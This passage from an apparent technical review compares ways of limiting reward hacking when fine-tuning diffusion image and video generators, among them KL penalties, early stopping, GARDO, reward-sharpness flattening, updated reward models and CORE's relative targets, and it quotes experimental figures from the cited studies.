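Adding the penalty to Shen and colleagues' face-video training cut the hacking rate from 58% to 10%. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, doubt that a penalty solves the problem. They trained two versions of Stable Diffusion using a critic, a network that looks at a half-finished picture and predicts the reward it will earn. When GenEval was the only reward, the pictures often showed the right objects but lost their backgrounds. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but once a penalised run reached about the same reward as an unpenalised one, its pictures had similar faults. Liang and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long training takes, but they give no figures for this comparison.

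To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the two runs at equal reward instead of after equal numbers of updates. They could save both generators throughout training, find versions with the same reward, and have people judge their outputs. If the outputs are equally damaged, the penalty helps only by keeping the reward low, and stopping an unpenalised run early would work just as well.

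Shen and colleagues' figures don't allow this comparison. Their penalised run ended at a FaceSim of 0.694 and their unpenalised run at 0.754, but they don't report the unpenalised run's hacking rate when it passed 0.694. The hacking rates they do report would fit Liang and colleagues' view, because those rates follow FaceSim closely, whichever safeguard was missing.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) came closest to an equal-reward test in *GARDO*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT, using GenEval as the reward, and tracked scores that were not part of the reward.

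| Training | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 21.85 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 22.54 | 13.9 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 21.96 | 13.7 |

The penalised run needed three times as many steps to get near the unpenalised run's reward, and its HPSv3 and PickScore both fell as its reward rose from 0.72 to 0.90. This supports Liang and colleagues. But at 0.90 its HPSv3 was still above the base model's, while the unpenalised run's had fallen by 4 points. The runs differed much less on the other two scores. PickScore fell by 0.44 with the penalty and 0.55 without it, and diversity fell by 8 and 10. The penalty therefore seems to have prevented some kinds of damage but not others. This is uncertain because the penalised run only reached a reward of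 0.90, compared with 0.94 for the unpenalised run, and a small last gain in reward can do a lot of harm, as it did in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

A simple model of training shows why a penalty might do no more than early stopping. Suppose that, without a penalty, the shares of different kinds of picture follow the same rule as in the invented example of laughing and frozen videos, with training time $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. Stopping at time $t$ then gives the same distribution that training with a penalty of $\beta = 1/t$ would converge to, so the two methods do the same damage at equal reward.

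A real network can't adjust each kind of picture separately. An update that corrects the number of apples may also blur the table they sit on. The blur doesn't lower the reward, but it does raise the penalty. This could explain why the HPSv3 score held up better in the penalised run.

The penalty can also make the generator worse at tasks it did not practise. In another experiment by He and colleagues, the generator practised drawing one to nine objects and then had to draw ten. It succeeded 28% of the time after training without a penalty, but only 9% of the time with $\beta = 0.04$.

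### Stopping early

Liang and colleagues found that adding HPS to the GenEval reward brought back richer scenes and delayed the shortcuts. They recommend early stopping because the shortcuts could still take over with long enough training. The extra rewards also slowed progress on the original one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.98 on GenEval when trained on that reward alone and 0.92 when trained on GenEval, HPS and a text-matching score together.

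Stopping training early adds almost no computing time, but the developer can't tell from the training reward when to stop. For a face reward, they would need a measure that copying doesn't improve, such as the copy-paste score. Liang and colleagues didn't test any similarity rewards.

### Penalising only the doubtful pictures

GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, tries to penalize only the pictures whose rewards look undeserved. They argue that most pictures don't need a penalty, and that penalizing a picture that gets a high reward because it is good only slows learning.

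For each picture $x$, GARDO calculates the share of the other pictures in the batch that $x$ beats on the training reward, written $w_{\text{train}}(x)$. It then does the same with two reward models that play no direct part in the reward, ImageReward and an aesthetic score. The uncertainty is the difference:

$$U(x) = w_{\text{train}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x) + w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x)\big)$$

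Suppose the reward is for legible text, and a picture of a shop sign beats 90% of the batch on legibility but only 20% and 30% on the other two scores. Its uncertainty is 0.65, which is high. At the start of training, the KL penalty applies only to the 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty. That share grows when average uncertainty rises above its recent range and shrinks when average uncertainty falls below that range.

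GARDO also updates the reference model used in the penalty, replacing it with the current generator whenever the generator has drifted past a set distance, or after 100 steps at most. Among pictures with above-average rewards, GARDO gives more weight to those that look least like the others for the same prompt.

He and colleagues tested it with two rewards, one for legible text (600 steps) and one for GenEval (2,000 steps), but not with HPSv3.

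| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text training | GenEval | HPSv3 after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The GenEval runs can be compared at equal reward. At a GenEval score of 0.95, HPSv3 was 6.73 without a penalty and 8.61 with the selective penalty and the moving anchor. A constraint can therefore change the result as well as the speed of training, although HPSv3 still ended below the base model's 9.70.

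The main concern with GARDO is that its reference model changes during training. An ordinary KL penalty pulls the generator towards the base model however long training lasts, whereas GARDO limits only the distance from a recent version of the generator. If the uncertainty check misses a flaw the generator has learned, the next reset makes that flaw part of the reference, and the penalty then discourages its removal. When He and colleagues extended the text run to 1,400 steps, the HPSv3 score fell only from 9.75 to 9.51, so this had not happened on a large scale.

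They also tried a much simpler change, which was to stop dividing each picture's grade by the spread of rewards in its group. This raised HPSv3 only slightly, from 6.73 to 6.91 on the GenEval task. (The run with a penalty on every picture includes this change too.)

*Astrolabe* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extended the selective penalty to video generators that work in consecutive chunks. The penalty gave higher scores for picture quality, motion and match to the text than either a uniform penalty or none. But these scores were the rewards used in training, so they show faster learning and provide little evidence about hacking. The figures for the run without a penalty are also identical to those listed elsewhere for a run without the text reward, so one of the two entries may be a mistake.

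GARDO runs additional models on every picture. He and colleagues call the extra computation negligible for images but leave open whether the method scales to video. Neither study used a similarity reward, for which the choice of extra models would matter a great deal. A group of reward models, often called an ensemble, exposes a bad output only if the models disagree about it. Several face-recognition networks would all give a copied face a high score, and an aesthetic model might well do the same. The ensemble would need a model that gives the copy a low score, such as one that checks whether the person is laughing as requested.

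### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which someone changes a photo's pixels so slightly that nobody notices, yet a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon. Backpropagation through a reward model may find similar tricks, with small changes to a picture that raise the score without improving it. Such tricks work where the score is steep, so Kim and Sim measure how far it drops when they alter the picture $x$ in the worst possible direction by a small distance $\rho$:

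$$S(x) = r(x) - \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\|$$

They call this the sharpness of the reward. To see whether it predicts hacking, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked sharpness along with two stand-ins for human preference, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so pictures tended to score worse on both when the reward was sharper.

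These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. PickScore and ImageReward are themselves reward models, with flaws that HPSv2 may share. The measurements also come from different points in a single training run, and any two quantities that change steadily during a run will correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

The remedy is to train on the flattened reward $r(x) - S(x)$, the lowest score in the picture's immediate neighbourhood. At each update, the method generates a picture and makes the small change to its pixels that lowers the score most. It changes the generator's weights in the same way. It then computes the update that would raise the score of the altered picture from the altered generator, and applies that update to the original weights. The reward model needs no retraining.

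Flattening improved AlignProp the most. On one set of prompts, ordinary AlignProp raised the training reward, HPSv2.1, from 23.6 to 24.9, while a separate score, PickScore, fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With flattening, HPSv2.1 reached 32.0 and PickScore rose to 21.53. Since both scores ended higher, flattening did more than slow the training down. PickScore had not fallen with ordinary ReFL, and there flattening brought only small gains, from 35.0 to 35.8 on HPSv2.1 and from 21.96 to 22.13 on PickScore. Seventeen people also compared pictures, but Kim and Sim describe that study as too small for firm conclusions.

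Flattening needs a reward that allows backpropagation. It also requires an extra gradient calculation for the weights, which probably nearly doubles the computation for each update, though Kim and Sim report no timings.

They didn't test a similarity reward either, and flattening may do little to prevent copying with one. FaceSim is a cosine, so it is flat at its peak, where a perfect copy sits. Its slope with respect to the angle is 0.44 at a similarity of 0.90 and 0.76 at 0.65. If the embedding is equally sensitive to small pixel changes for both faces, flattening would take more away from the laughing face at 0.65 than from the frozen one at 0.90. Flattening should work against faces that get high scores from the recognition network through fine, invisible patterns, but a frozen face doesn't get its score that way.

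### Updating the reward model during training

A reward model learns from a fixed set of pictures, but training can lead the generator to produce pictures unlike any in that set. Some researchers therefore keep retraining the reward model on the generator's latest output.

In *DiffusionReward*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept updating the reward model while training a generator for face restoration, which turns a blurred or damaged photo into a sharp one. They first fine-tuned the reward model HPSv2 on pairs of face pictures, which raised its agreement with people from 63% to 88% on 360 test pairs. As the generator trained, they regularly updated the reward model to score undamaged photos higher than the generator's newest restorations, so that a flaw that had started to earn a high score would lose its advantage.

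The table shows the results for DiffBIR, one of the generators. MUSIQ is an automatic score for picture quality, and the last column shows how far facial features such as the eyes and mouth are from their true positions.

| Version | MUSIQ | Aesthetic score | Position error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.46 | 5.79 | 2.27 |
| Fixed reward model | 71.12 | 5.61 | 1.88 |
| Updated reward model | 74.82 | 5.85 | 1.86 |
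| Updated, without the limit on weights | 70.67 | 5.75 | 1.86 |

With the fixed reward model, the generator added acne-like marks to faces, and both quality scores fell below the base model's. Updating the reward model removed the marks, but updating wasn't enough by itself. Quality fell again when Wu and colleagues removed a penalty for moving the generator's weights away from their starting values (last row). MUSIQ is not a fully independent measure here, because it was used to help label the pairs that trained the reward model.

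The method measures resemblance with a separate loss, which compares the output with the undamaged photo. That photo has the right expression and lighting, so matching it closely is the goal. The experiment therefore doesn't test the case where a user wants the same person with a different expression. The method also requires a correct output for every training example, which most requests to an image generator don't have.

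Su, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *CORE* that a reward model trained only to prefer real pictures to generated ones can succeed by detecting traces of the generator that people would never notice. It then rewards pictures for looking real rather than for being good. In their work on video, they add real clips with poor motion or other faults, and train the reward model to rank good real clips above both the generated clips and the poor real ones.

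A reward model that reads the compressed, still-noisy video directly avoids the computation needed to decode it, but also gives training a more direct way to exploit the score. In one experiment, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 was trained on a fixed reward model of this kind. Its videos began to blur by step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. Mixing in ordinary training on real videos slowed the decline, but after 1,000 steps the reward had risen from 0.64 to 0.74 while the dynamic degree, a measure of motion, had fallen from 68 to 28.

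Updating the reward model did not prevent this either. In one run, the dynamic degree rose to 90 at step 300, then dropped to 78 at step 400 and 19 at step 750. Stopping at step 300 would have produced a generator whose videos had more motion than the base model's.

Su and colleagues attribute the collapse to the target score. They had set it at 0.9, but the reward model gave about 0.55 to real and generated clips alike. Because the generator never reached the target, every update kept pushing for a higher score. They replaced it with a relative target, under which a generated clip only has to score as high as a real clip for the same prompt. On 44% of the generator's steps, the clip met this target and the reward stopped pushing for a higher score.

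They then trained versions with different targets from the same starting point for 100 steps each.

| Target | Dynamic degree | Moving clips out of 72 | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1 | 49 | 67.9 |
| Absolute | 56.9 | 41 | 64.1 |
| Relative | 69.4 | 50 | 65.9 |

The results for the two targets differ by nine clips, with one run per target, and 100 steps are too few to show that the relative target would prevent a later collapse. But the direction of the difference fits the explanation.

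The full method adds a term that pulls the internal features of each generated clip towards those of the real one. This raised the number of moving clips to about 60, but Su and colleagues say it did so by making the generator copy the real clip's camera and object motion. In the main results, the full method averages 84.1 over six VBench scores, but two runs at the same step in the appendix average 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the base model's 81.4.

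CORE takes just about two hours to run on four H100 GPUs, but it needs good and poor real videos for the training prompts. Su and colleagues tested only this one small generator, and they rewarded video quality, not resemblance to a reference.

The relative target would be easy to adapt to faces. A developer could stop rewarding increases in FaceSim above the average for two real photos of the same person, which was 0.68 in Cheng and colleagues' data. In the invented example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and no ceiling, 40% of the trained generator's videos were frozen and 33% showed the right person laughing. Counting every score above 0.68 as 0.68 changes these shares to 9% and 64%, while videos of the wrong person stay at about 2%. The right ceiling would depend on the photos, since the average for real pairs differs between collections.
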